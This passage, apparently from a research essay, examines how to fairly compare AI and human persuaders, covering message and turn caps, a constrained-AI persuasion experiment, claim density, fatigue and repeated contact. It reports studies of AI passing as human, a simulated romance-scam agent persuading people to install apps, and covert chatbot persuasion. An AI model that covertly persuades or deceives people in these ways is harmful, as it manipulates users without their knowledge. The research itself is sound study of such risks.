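The most common cap limits the length of each message. Jones and Bergen limited each message to 300 characters and blocked pasting, so participants couldn't bring in prepared text. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) used the same limit in a persuasion game with eight turns. That gives each player at most 2,400 characters, or roughly 480 words, for the whole game.

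A player can get around a cap on message length by sending more messages, unless the rules also limit turns. Even with both limits, a model can fill all 300 characters of every message with several compressed arguments, while a person who types 60 characters per message uses only a fifth of the allowance. A shared cap equalizes how much the two players write only if both reach it.

Matching the number of messages has the opposite weakness, because their length can still differ. In the Mafia games that Eckhaus and colleagues ran with humans and one AI agent, the software prompted the agent to speak when it was sending less than an equal share of the messages and to hold back when it was sending more. This kept the counts close, with averages of 4.28 messages per day phase for the agent and 4.54 for human players. But the agent's messages averaged 10.67 words and the humans' averaged 4.19,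 even though the researchers had asked the agent for short messages. Multiplying these averages gives about 46 words per day phase for the agent and 19 for a human. The agent and the humans still won at similar rates, so the extra words didn't give it an obvious advantage.

Caps per turn suit formal debates. *Auto-Arena* (2024), a system in which models debate each other in front of model judges, usually gives a debater 300 words to answer the question and another 300 to criticize the opponent and raise a new question. Both debaters get the same number of words and actions. A debater can exploit such a cap by making many brief accusations, since answering an accusation convincingly often takes more words than making it. The last speaker can also save a new claim for the final turn, when the other side can't reply. The judges in *Auto-Arena* have instructions to choose the shorter of two equally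 good answers, which is a useful extra safeguard against padding.

The effect of a cap also depends on its unit. *Auto-Arena* counts tokens and treats a word as four-thirds of a token, so that models that split text differently face the same limit. A cap in characters favours abbreviations, while a cap in words favours long words and doesn't limit dense phrasing. None of these units measures the number of claims, which correlated closely with persuasive impact in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

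A cap per game gives each player a fixed allowance and lets them choose when to use it. This is attractive for Mafia, where timing is part of the skill. But a player can also stay quiet until just before a vote and then flood the chat. If the cap covers only the number of messages, the player can also make each one very long.

A low cap on the total number of turns can hide an ability that takes time to show. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one AI agent tries to shift another's position over a series of alternating sessions, in which it can publish findings and respond to what appears on a shared forum. In a pilot with one pair of models, the share of runs with a large shift rose as the researchers raised the limit from eight turns to 16, 32 and 64, and levelled off by 64. They used 16 turns in their main experiments to save time and money, so those experiments probably understate what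 the persuader could do with more turns.

More turns can also help the target of persuasion. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* includes a setup called consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and a judge asks it questions. Consultants arguing for a wrong answer became less persuasive as the number of rounds increased. The researchers suspect that the judge became less deferential as it asked more questions. If so, a tight cap on turns would protect a deceiver from questions that might expose it.

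A cap per recipient limits the advantage of running several conversations at once. By the pair counts above, Cicero sent about 25 to 27 messages to each human opponent, and humans sent about 15 to 17. A limit of 15 would have brought these counts much closer. But a player could get around it by asking an ally to pass on a message. In a group chat, where everyone reads everything, a cap per recipient is the same as a cap per game.

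### Making a model keep to the limit

Telling a model to be brief doesn't work reliably. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models followed a target length only loosely; some wrote too much and others too little. In the debate experiments, Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than the prompt asked for. The researchers asked for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150, which still allows one side to write twice as much as the other.

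Rejecting messages of the wrong length also gives the model another draft. The extra draft may not help much if the software checks only length, but if the model can see why its first attempt failed and improve the argument as well, the length check has given it extra preparation.

Cutting messages off enforces a length limit, but may remove the conclusion or the request itself. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* cut off long model outputs this way, but blocked humans from sending messages that were too long, which gave them a chance to rewrite. It would be fairer to tell the model how much space it has left and let it revise under the same conditions as a person.

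### Volume in three comparisons with people

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared the language model Llama 3.1 405B with 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn Oxford-style debates, in which two sides formally argue for and against a motion. Five independent raters read each anonymized debate, chose a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

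With 100 debates, the margin of error on that win rate could be up to ten points either way, so the result fits a modest lead for either side. The model generally scored higher than humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. The six-turn format prevented either side from winning by sending more messages, but the abstract gives no word limit, and without one we can't infer from the near-tie how the model would do at equal length. Llama 3.1 is also far behind current models, so the result is a poor guide to how a strong one would do.

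In the Mafia comparison by Kao and colleagues, the AI agents could choose freely whether to speak, and the game rules did not limit the number or length of their messages. The day phase lasted two and a half minutes. Dividing the average number of messages by the average number of days gives about 85 messages per day phase. At 110 words each, that is roughly 9,300 words, which would take a person about 39 minutes to read at 240 words per minute. The human groups wrote about 140 words per day phase.

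No human could have taken part in the AI games at that pace. After the first day, the detector named at least one mafia member in 46% of the human games. In the AI games it did so in 31%, slightly below the 38% expected from random guesses, so the thousands of words in those games had given it no measurable help.

The difference in the detector's accuracy between AI and human games shrank on the second and third days and reversed on the fourth, when the detector was right in 78% of the AI games and 62.5% of the human ones. This somewhat supports Kao and colleagues' view that long transcripts didn't overwhelm the detector, since the AI transcripts were longest by then. But only nine AI games and eight human games reached the fourth day. A better test would cap the AI agents at the human players' averages of about 23 messages per day for the whole group and six words per message, and rerun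 the same detector.

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game with tight limits on messages. Two anonymous players chatted for two minutes, and each then guessed whether the other was a person or a bot. Players had to take turns, with 20 seconds to write each message and a maximum of 100 characters. A typical chat had four or five messages per side, so nobody could send much more than about 100 words in total. The bots also waited before replying, to imitate human typing.

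The 100-character limit is fairly close to what a person can type in the 20 seconds allowed. One hundred characters is about 20 words, and someone who types 30 to 60 words per minute can write 10 to 20 words in that time. A fast typist could just about reach the limit, while a slow one would get only halfway. A bot could reach it every time, but its advantage in volume would be at most about two to one, compared with almost 70 to one in the Mafia transcripts.

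More than 1.5 million people played the game in its first month. They correctly guessed whether they were talking to a person or a bot in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against a bot. The bots fooled people the other 40% of the time, with almost no advantage in volume. Passing as human is a narrower task than persuading someone to act, but it requires giving another person a false belief.

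The strict limits may also have helped the bots. Two minutes and a few short messages leave little room for follow-up questions, and Jannai and colleagues note that Alan Turing, who proposed the test, imagined five minutes of questioning. Even within these limits, players identified the bot 68% of the time in 2,500 chats about geopolitical conflicts, perhaps because the bots lacked up-to-date information. Personal questions, which many players thought would expose a bot, worked no better than average.

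## An experiment that held AI to human speed and message length

In the second of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues limited length and speed together. Some of the AI persuaders had to write about as much per message as an elite debater does, and wait about as long before sending it. (The paper's November 2026 revision changed some of the figures in the June version.)

### The conversations and the score

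The researchers recruited the persuadees, all adults fluent in English, through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Persuadees earned about £12 an hour and could take part up to five times, each time on a different issue. The ten issues were statements about British policy that each included a drawback. One was that the UK should raise the state pension age even though this would keep more people in demanding jobs until their late 60s.

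Each persuadee's attitude score was the average of three ratings from 0 to 100. The website paired persuadees at random with a coached debater, an ordinary AI persuader or a *constrained AI*, an AI persuader held to the message length and response time of human persuaders. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was a person. The two sides took turns, and the persuadee could leave after the second turn or continue up to the tenth.

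The control group had a neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o. People's answers can drift when they see the same question twice, and the control group's ratings show by how much. The published estimates also adjust for the first rating, the issue and the persuadee's number of previous conversations, and they allow for differences among persuaders and among persuadees.

The human persuaders were 43 of the debaters who had lost to AI in the first experiment. They came back after about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The AI persuaders were leading commercial models instructed to persuade by giving information.

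### How the constraint worked

In the first experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to send each one. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues set targets of 51 words and 92 seconds for the constrained AI, close to the debaters' averages.

The software delayed each message by a time drawn at random from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its extremes cut off. The waits varied, as a person's do, without becoming absurdly long or short. The average wait is close to what an assumed typing speed would give. Jones and Bergen's typing formula would delay a 51-word message (about 255 characters) by roughly 80 to 90 seconds.

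Length was harder, because the models didn't reliably keep to a target. Hackenburg and colleagues decided to match the average over the whole experiment instead of each message, and they reset the length they asked for every day. For each model, the new target was:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned sample that the researchers have already collected. The numerator is what remains of the model's word allowance after the messages already sent, and the denominator is the share of the sample still to be collected.

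Suppose that 40% of the sample has been collected and a model has averaged 60 words per message instead of 51. The new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If the model meets that target for the rest of the sample, its final average will be 51.

The model probably won't match the target exactly, so the target needs resetting. Suppose it overshoots again and averages 50 words until 70% of the sample has been collected. Its running average is then about 55.7 words, and the formula gives a new target of 40. If it overshoots by the same five words to the end, its final average is 52.5, close to the debaters' average even though it never met the target in the prompt.

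The method matches only averages, so in this example persuadees in the first weeks would meet a wordier AI than those in the last. Corrections can also get severe near the end. A model that has averaged 53 words with 5% of the sample left would need to write 13-word messages to finish on target. These problems matter fairly little when comparing group averages, but any single conversation may not have been a fair contest.

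### What happened to the lead

Without limits on speed and message length, the AI shifted attitudes 4.1 percentage points further than the coached debaters did (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.7). With the limits, its lead was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The interval around the zero estimate is wide enough that a constrained AI could be slightly better or slightly worse than coached debaters. But the results are very hard to reconcile with a constrained AI that kept its 4 pp lead.

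Some of the rows in this table come from multiplying or dividing published averages, so they are approximate:

| | Unconstrained AI | Constrained AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Persuader's words per conversation | About 1,900 | About 350 | About 280 |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | About 37 | About 12 | About 4.6 |
| Lead over coached debaters | 4.1 pp | 0.0 pp | – |

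The coached debaters moved attitudes by 9.7 percentage points compared with the control chat. The constrained AI therefore moved them by about as much, and the unconstrained AI by about 14 points. Under the constraints, the AI kept around 70% of its persuasive effect with less than a fifth of the words.

The people who tied with the constrained AI were also very unusual. Ordinary members of the public in the first experiment had an impact of 4.7 percentage points, about half that of the constrained AI in the second. This comparison is less secure than the others because it runs across two experiments, but the gap is large. Writing more and faster may explain why AI beats champion debaters who have studied it for eight hours, but it doesn't seem to be the whole reason AI beats everyone else.

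The tie also comes from an experiment on policy opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't constrain the AI in their fundraising experiment, where it raised 10.8 pence more than professional canvassers did from a £1 bonus. They cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. If donations depend less on the amount of information, a length limit might reduce the AI's lead less in fundraising.

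### The claim-density account

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it delivered more information. They measure this by *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. An automated system picks out the claims in each message and searches the web to check them.

The measure comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with almost 77,000 people in the UK. A model counted the claims, and its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers assigned the AI's persuasion strategy at random. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best and was 27% more effective than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Strategies such as storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral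 values did less well. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in impact across all conditions.

In the 2026 experiment, the constraint cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Persuadees seem to have noticed, as their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only six or seven points, and ratings of how human the AI seemed rose by 7.5 points. The constraint seems to have reduced the information in the conversations more than their warmth.

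The correlation across 13 groups of persuaders, where claim density accounts for 89% of the variation in impact, is weaker evidence than the constraint. (It uses a logarithmic scale, so going from five claims to ten counts for as much as going from ten to 20.)

The experiment randomly assigned persuadees to the limited or the unlimited AI. The two versions used the same strategy but differed in the length of their messages and how long they took to arrive. The 4.2 percentage-point difference between them must therefore come from those changes, apart from sampling error and any effect of people dropping out.

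Nobody assigned claim counts to the 13 groups in this way. Debaters make more claims than random members of the public, but they also have years of practice, prepare more and compete for larger prizes. If any of these made them more persuasive other than by increasing the number of claims, the graph would look the same. The AI groups also wrote far more than the human groups, so a plot of impact against word count might look similar.

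Averaging also removes most of the scatter, because it reduces thousands of conversations to 13 points. A line can fit those averages closely even if claims predict very little about any one conversation. The fit among human persuaders alone, also 89%, is based on only four groups, and a correlation that strong among four points turns up by chance about 6% of the time.

### Where the account doesn't fit

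The constrained AI made more than two and a half times as many claims as the coached debaters but persuaded no better, which suggests that the number of claims was not the main factor. Coaching had added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three claims to about 4.6.

By a rough calculation, the constrained AI should have led the debaters by about 3.6 pp, but the confidence interval for its lead stops at 1.6 pp. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and came with 4.2 pp more impact, or about 2.6 pp per doubling. Going from the debaters' 4.6 claims to the constrained AI's 12 is nearly 1.4 doublings, which at the same rate gives the 3.6 pp. The older figure of 0.30 pp per claim implies a lead of about 2.2 pp, which is also too high.

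The paper's regression comparing human and AI persuaders who made the same number of claims gives weak evidence of this. The two were about equal when the constrained AI was left out, but humans were 1.4 percentage points ahead when it was included, though the interval just reached zero (−0.1 to 3.0).

The debaters may therefore have persuaded people more with each claim than the AI did. They might have chosen facts that suited the person in front of them or explained them better, which would be manipulation skill in the sense that matters here. But the difference could have other causes. The AI had to fit its facts into short messages, with about 3.4 claims per 100 words compared with 1.9 when it could write freely, and a fact may persuade less when there is little room to explain it. The claim counter may also split an AI's tidy sentences into separate claims more readily than a person's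 loose ones. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

An older contest also suggests that persuasion depends on more than facts. In 2019 the debater Harish Natarajan faced IBM's Project Debater, a program built for spoken debates, on whether to subsidize preschool. As a former competitive debater recounts in *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, support for the program's side fell from 79% to 62% while support for Natarajan's rose from 13% to 30%. Yet the audience distinguished being informative from being convincing, since 58% thought the program had given them the more enriching content and only 20% chose Natarajan. According to the essay, he offered fewer facts but framed them better. This was one debate against a system far weaker than today's, and with 79% already on its side, the program had few people left to win over.

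### How closely the two sides matched

The constrained AI matched the debaters on each message but not over the whole conversation. Its conversations lasted 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so it delivered about a quarter more words, roughly 350 to their 280. The difference would have been larger if coaching hadn't led the debaters to write about ten more words per message than before, when the AI's target length was set.

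Hackenburg and colleagues rightly conclude from the turn counts that longer conversations can't be why the unconstrained AI won, because the constrained AI kept people talking just as long and still lost the lead. But the same counts also mean that the constrained AI and the debaters were not matched on volume when they tied.

It's hard to say how much difference the extra turns made. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. Conversation clearly helps, but these figures don't measure what a sixth turn adds to the first five. If the extra turns did help, a comparison at equal volume would have favoured the debaters, who achieved the same result with fewer.

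Forcing every conversation to last five turns would remove a source of unequal volume, but it would also remove some of the persuader's skill from the comparison. Persuadees decided when to leave, so the length of a conversation depended partly on the persuader. Someone who stayed for six turns may have found the discussion interesting, and holding a person's interest is arguably part of persuasion. Leaving after three turns may have meant that the person was bored or already agreed.

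Dropout is a smaller concern. About 4% of the persuadees in this experiment never gave a final rating, with fewer dropouts in the AI and control groups than in the others. Hackenburg and colleagues checked that their main finding, AI's lead over humans, holds even under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people. A difference of zero is more sensitive to dropout than a difference of 4 percentage points, because a small bias in either direction could turn it into a narrow lead.

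### The rules on pasting and typing

The platform also prevented the human persuaders from pasting text into the chat and from typing while they waited for the persuadee to reply.

Without the rule against pasting text, a debater could have copied arguments from another chatbot, and the experiment would have compared AI with AI. But the rule also meant that debaters who had spent about 16 paid hours researching the issues had to retype every statistic they wanted to use.

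The ban on typing ahead is odder, because people using ordinary messaging apps often start on their next point while the other person is still writing. If a persuadee takes 40 seconds to write a message, someone who types 40 words a minute could draft about 27 words, half of a typical debater's reply. They might have to change the draft once the message arrived, but they would rarely have to start over.

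The debaters' 95-second pace was therefore partly a result of the website's rules. Holding the AI to that pace passed those rules on to it, which is fair for this contest but makes "human speed" less general than it sounds. Political campaigns already hold text conversations with voters on a large scale, and a campaigner with a file of prepared answers could send far more than 54 words every minute and a half.

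This suggests an experiment that speeds up the human debaters instead of slowing down the AI. They could paste from notes they had written themselves and type whenever they liked. If their claims per conversation rose and the AI's lead shrank, the throughput explanation would look much stronger. It would be in serious doubt if the debaters sent twice as many facts but persuaded no better.

### Length or delay?

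Separating the effect of length from that of delay would take four groups, and the experiment had two of them:

| | Replies at once | Replies after about 92 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **About 294 words** | Unconstrained AI | Not in the experiment |
| **About 51 words** | Not in the experiment | Constrained AI |

With all four, a researcher could see what each limit does alone, and whether the two together do more or less than the sum.

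Even without the missing groups, the turn counts give some indication of how slower replies affected the conversations. The experiment limited how many turns people could take, and it had no short countdown like the one that ends a round of Diplomacy. The essay on competitive debating describes the AI as winning "given equal time", but the rules equalized turns rather than time. In such a chat, a slow reply reduces how much the persuader can say only if the other person leaves. On average, persuadees waited about ten minutes in total and still stayed for 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 with the instant AI.

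So the fall from 37 claims to 12 came almost entirely from the shorter messages. If claims are what persuade, the length limit did most of the work and the delay did little. (It's possible that the delay drove some people away while the shorter messages kept others, and that the two happened to cancel out.)

The delay could still have affected people's impressions. People who used virtual agents in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) rated the slower ones as less competent and less engaging, which might explain some of the drop in the constrained AI's ratings. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), however, participants said in 45% of 140 written comments that delays had little or no effect. In 31% they took delays as a sign that the AI was thinking, and in 14% they doubted that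 the system was working properly. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuadees also didn't know they were talking to an AI, and a minute and a half is a normal wait for a person to write 50 words.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) provides better evidence on length alone. The researchers asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it. In one group, they told the model to be as brief as it could while still persuading. This cut the AI's output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and its claims from about 26 to 18. Belief in the theory fell by 13.8 points with the brief AI and by 10.9 with the usual one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

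This result is compatible with the idea that length was decisive, because Costello and colleagues could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, which is more than half of the usual effect. They also shortened the AI's output much less. Their brief AI still wrote 588 words and made 18 claims, compared with about 350 words and 12 claims for Hackenburg and colleagues' constrained AI. At the rate worked out above, 2.6 pp per doubling, going from 26 claims to 18 would reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, far too little for this experiment to detect.

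Taking away the evidence did make the AI less persuasive. When Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The brief AI had kept most of its evidence and dropped much of its friendly talk, apparently without becoming less persuasive. The researchers suspect that finding the right piece of evidence for a particular believer matters more than the amount. That may be truer of conspiracy theories, where people had just explained what convinced them, than of pensions or immigration. If it holds for policy too, a length limit makes an AI less persuasive mainly when it leaves no room for the fact that would have worked.

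Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, a summary by the study's lead author, calls limiting chatbots to human speed and message length "a concrete mitigation labs and regulators can act on". If the difference comes from length, a rule that only slowed chatbots down would annoy users and leave the chatbots nearly as persuasive. A chatbot under both limits would still argue about as well as a coached champion debater, and it could hold as many conversations at once as its owner could pay for.

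## Tirelessness and repeated contact

People use "tirelessness" to mean three different abilities: running many conversations at once, keeping quality steady over a long session, and being willing to keep contacting the same person for weeks.

A test that lasts a single session can detect only steady quality, and only if the session is long enough for people to get tired. It can't detect persistence, because neither side comes back. It usually ignores parallel conversations too. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged their scores over conversations, so an AI that talked to 500 people at once would score the same as one that talked to them one at a time. (Diplomacy is an exception, because parallel talks within a turn can affect who wins.)

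### Fatigue within a session

Human persuaders in those experiments often held several conversations in a row, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the persuaders didn't become less effective as they went on. The coached debaters averaged about 25 conversations each, and the professional canvassers about 51 in the experiment on policy attitudes. So fatigue is unlikely to explain much of the AI's lead.

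Still, the website was open for only four hours a day. At 14 minutes each, a persuader could have at most 17 conversations before a night's rest. Practice may also have hidden some fatigue, if people improved about as fast as they tired.

A Diplomacy game can last nearly as long as one of those sessions, but the work is different. The debaters had each conversation with a new partner, on an issue they had already researched, and a blunder in one conversation did no harm in the next. Three hours into a game, a Diplomacy player has to maintain several alliances and remember which promises were lies, often just before the decisive betrayals.

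There is some evidence that players get worse over a session of League of Legends, a fast team battle game. Sapienza, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Individual performance in team-based online games*, analysed about 242,000 matches by 16,665 players. They counted matches as one session if the breaks between them lasted no more than 15 minutes. In sessions of three or more matches, the win rate fell by more than 10% between the first match and the last. Inexperienced players declined far more than very experienced ones.

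Some of this decline may have nothing to do with fatigue. Suppose a player wins half of all matches and never tires, but stops playing after 40% of losses and 30% of wins. Wins would then make up 43% of the last matches in a session (0.3 / 0.7), but 54% of the first matches in longer sessions (0.7 / 1.3). Sapienza and colleagues showed that the decline disappeared when they shuffled the order of each player's matches, but shuffling would also remove a decline caused by players stopping more often after losses. They also found that recent results helped predict whether a player would stop, so the problem is realistic.

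Call centres are closer to persuasion, since the work consists of talking to strangers. Collewet and Sauermann (2017), in *Working Hours and Productivity*, studied 332 agents at a Dutch call centre where managers set the hours centrally, which helps rule out that agents worked longer on days when they felt energetic. When hours rose by 1%, calls answered rose by only 0.9%. At that rate, an agent who worked eight hours instead of four would answer 87% more calls, or about 7% fewer per hour. Most of the agents worked part-time, and Collewet and Sauermann expect fatigue to be much stronger in full-time work.

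The agents slowed down on longer days, but their call quality rose slightly. A persuader who tired in the same way would be almost as effective in an untimed chat, but would send fewer messages in a five-minute negotiation turn.

Other evidence suggests that fatigue matters less than people assume. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) used the judgements of staff at a national medical advice line to test whether making decisions tires people and eventually makes their later decisions worse. They found no support for this idea. They also point out that most earlier evidence came from researchers analysing past sequences of decisions without registering their analysis in advance. The League of Legends study has a similar weakness.

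### A week of texting

Persistence should matter most where trust takes time to build. Romance-baiting scammers befriend or court someone by text for weeks or months, then steer them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the trust-building stage over seven days on WhatsApp.

The 22 participants came mostly from a university community. Each texted with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day and believed both were people. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now old models. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

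The AI succeeded with 46% of participants (ten people) and the humans with 18% (four people). Participants also trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

The trust result is firmer than the installation result. With so few installations, the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. If nobody did, a gap this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. If all four people who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, it would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The requests also differed, since the humans recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app.

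It's hard to tell how much stamina contributed. After a long silence, the agent's software could restart the conversation, unless the participant seemed to have signed off. The human partners texted as part of their regular jobs. Participants may have written more to the AI because it was always ready to chat, or because they liked it more. One participant described it as "a very good listener".

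Gressel and colleagues removed some of the AI's advantage by delaying its replies, sometimes by minutes, and taking it offline overnight, although it would still answer someone who wrote to it late. It also wasn't perfectly consistent, and made mistakes such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself a second time. Participants readily accepted its excuse that it was forgetful that day.

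The rule of 15 minutes a day also guaranteed that participants would keep talking to both partners. Real scammers lose many of their targets early on, and this experiment couldn't show whether an AI would lose fewer.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In a much larger experiment, weeks of contact changed people's political views very little. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

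The covert arguments moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation moved it by 21. (These figures come from a question with two possible answers, so they aren't comparable with shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. In standard deviations, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36.)

This doesn't show that repetition is useless, because the two kinds of persuasion differed in much more than the number of contacts. The covert chatbot could argue only when its topic came up, so someone who used it for recipes and spreadsheets might hardly have encountered the argument. Even then, it had to hide its aim, while the open chatbot could argue throughout. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. A clean test of repetition would compare one open conversation with several, but no group had several.

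The result is more informative about persistence in ordinary life. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tirelessness does little to help a chatbot persuade people if the subject rarely comes up.

### Decay and repeated contact

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from their attitude experiments to rate the same policies again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and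 a half months later.

Much of the loss of persuasive effect probably happens early. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgement that lasted at least two weeks, but only 47 people completed the follow-up.

Decay makes repeated contact valuable because each new conversation can add to what remains of the earlier effect. Suppose each conversation moves opinion by 10 points and 40% of the effect remains a month later. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, monthly conversations would eventually raise the total to 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, just after each conversation, and it would fall to about 7 points before the next. The effect of a single conversation would almost disappear within half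 a year.

The decay seems to slow over time. At a constant rate, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point in ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found 1.9 points. If 14% of each effect were permanent and the permanent parts added up, twelve monthly conversations would move opinion by about 29 points instead of 17.

That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the twelfth conversation works as well as the first. A listener who has already heard the best arguments may have little left to learn, or may stop replying. Hackenburg and colleagues call for experiments on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

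The value of persistence also depends on the deadline. If only a vote on a known date matters, one conversation the day before produces 10 of the 17 points in the simpler model, and the eleven earlier conversations add only seven.

A human could call back every month too. Twelve conversations of 14 minutes take 2.8 hours, which would cost £84 per listener at the debaters' basic pay of £30 an hour. For a campaign trying to reach thousands of voters, cost would become a problem long before fatigue did.

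### Many conversations at once

CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that AI agents working for American political campaigns can hold thousands of conversations in a day. One firm had sent more than 3 million texts during the 2026 midterm campaign, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. The main limit on the number of conversations was still getting voters to reply.

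People also hold text conversations in parallel. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations and describe workers, many of them victims of human trafficking, who manage dozens of chats at a time. Insiders said the main barrier to automation was that this labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. An organisation with enough workers can match an AI's total output, so total output is weak evidence of how well either persuades.

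An experimenter can easily keep this advantage out of a comparison by scoring each conversation separately and reporting the number of people reached as its own result. In a group game, where the conversations affect one another, the experimenter would have to limit how many a player can hold at once.

### Controls for stamina

Short sessions are the simplest way to keep human fatigue from affecting the score. But they also remove the difficulties of long deception, such as keeping a story consistent for hours, so they suit a conversation about pensions better than a game of Diplomacy.

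In a long game, rest breaks are a better choice. Everyone should stop at the same time, and the experimenter should pause the AI too, or it can spend the break planning. Human players may also think about the game during the break, which is harder to prevent. To test whether breaks help, researchers could randomly vary when they occur and track performance against the time since the last one. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) uses that measure to analyze about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish medical helpline, but the breaks were not randomly timed.

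Another option is to let several people share one seat and work in shifts. Scam operations already do this. Several operators often maintain the same persona, and senior staff take over when it's time to extract money. A team can stay fresh all week, but each new member has to catch up on the conversation, and the other person may notice a change in tone. This design compares an AI with an organisation, which is arguably the right comparison for somebody worried about scams but is less informative about any one person's skill.

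The natural way to control for persistence is to fix the number of contacts. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is a useful template, although it had no human persuaders. In that study, 770 Italian adults each had four conversations with a model, one week apart, always on the same topic and always ten turns long. The model was told to keep its replies to about 100 words. A comparison could randomly assign people to a human or an AI on that schedule, and give some people in each group only one conversation to measure the effect of repetition.

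Dropouts would be a serious problem. Of the 2,644 people who registered for Carrillo and colleagues' study, only 814 completed all four conversations. If one persuader drives away everyone who finds it annoying, the people who remain will make it look better than it is. Researchers should try to get a final rating from everyone they assigned, including those who stopped replying. They should also count reminders as contacts, since a persuader limited to four conversations could otherwise send friendly messages daily.

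## Memory of the game and access to information

A person who tries to persuade the same people over hours or weeks has to keep track of what everyone said. Many AI agents don't have to remember this, because their developers put a record of the messages into every prompt. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), which measures how often models break promises over 20 rounds, each prompt contains all the public messages so far and every private message the agent has received. A person in the same game would have to rely on memory or scroll back through the chat.

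### What a full transcript makes possible

Suppose Dana says on the first day of a Mafia game that she has suspected Omar from the start, and on the third day that she has always trusted him. A player with the transcript can quote both messages, but if a player only half remembers the first and says that Dana seems to have changed her mind, she can deny it.

The same record also helps a player who lies. A Diplomacy player who has promised the same region to two neighbours must maintain both stories and remember who heard which. In the games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, the average human player sent or received about 240 messages, so a liar had many messages to keep track of.

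A record also makes it possible to check promises against votes. *SocialGym* (2026) does this with software for games in which players vote one another out. Across five models, votes matched declared alliances in 83% to 98% of checks and announced joint votes in 81% to 92%. Because the models kept most of their promises, a broken one is worth noticing, and a player with a table of promises and votes would notice it immediately.

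Such a table wouldn't show why a player broke the promise. When weak models called for a vote against someone and then voted differently, they tended to pick a player nobody had named. Strong models switched to another player's proposal once their own had lost support. Both would appear in the table as broken promises, but only the strong models' switch is sensible politics, and neither is necessarily a lie.

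### Perfect recall and recall in practice

In game theory, a player has *perfect recall* if they never forget anything they knew or did. The formal definition uses information sets, which are groups of positions that a player can't tell apart when it is their turn to move. A player has perfect recall if, for any two positions in the same information set, they went through the same earlier information sets and made the same choices, in the same order, to reach either one.

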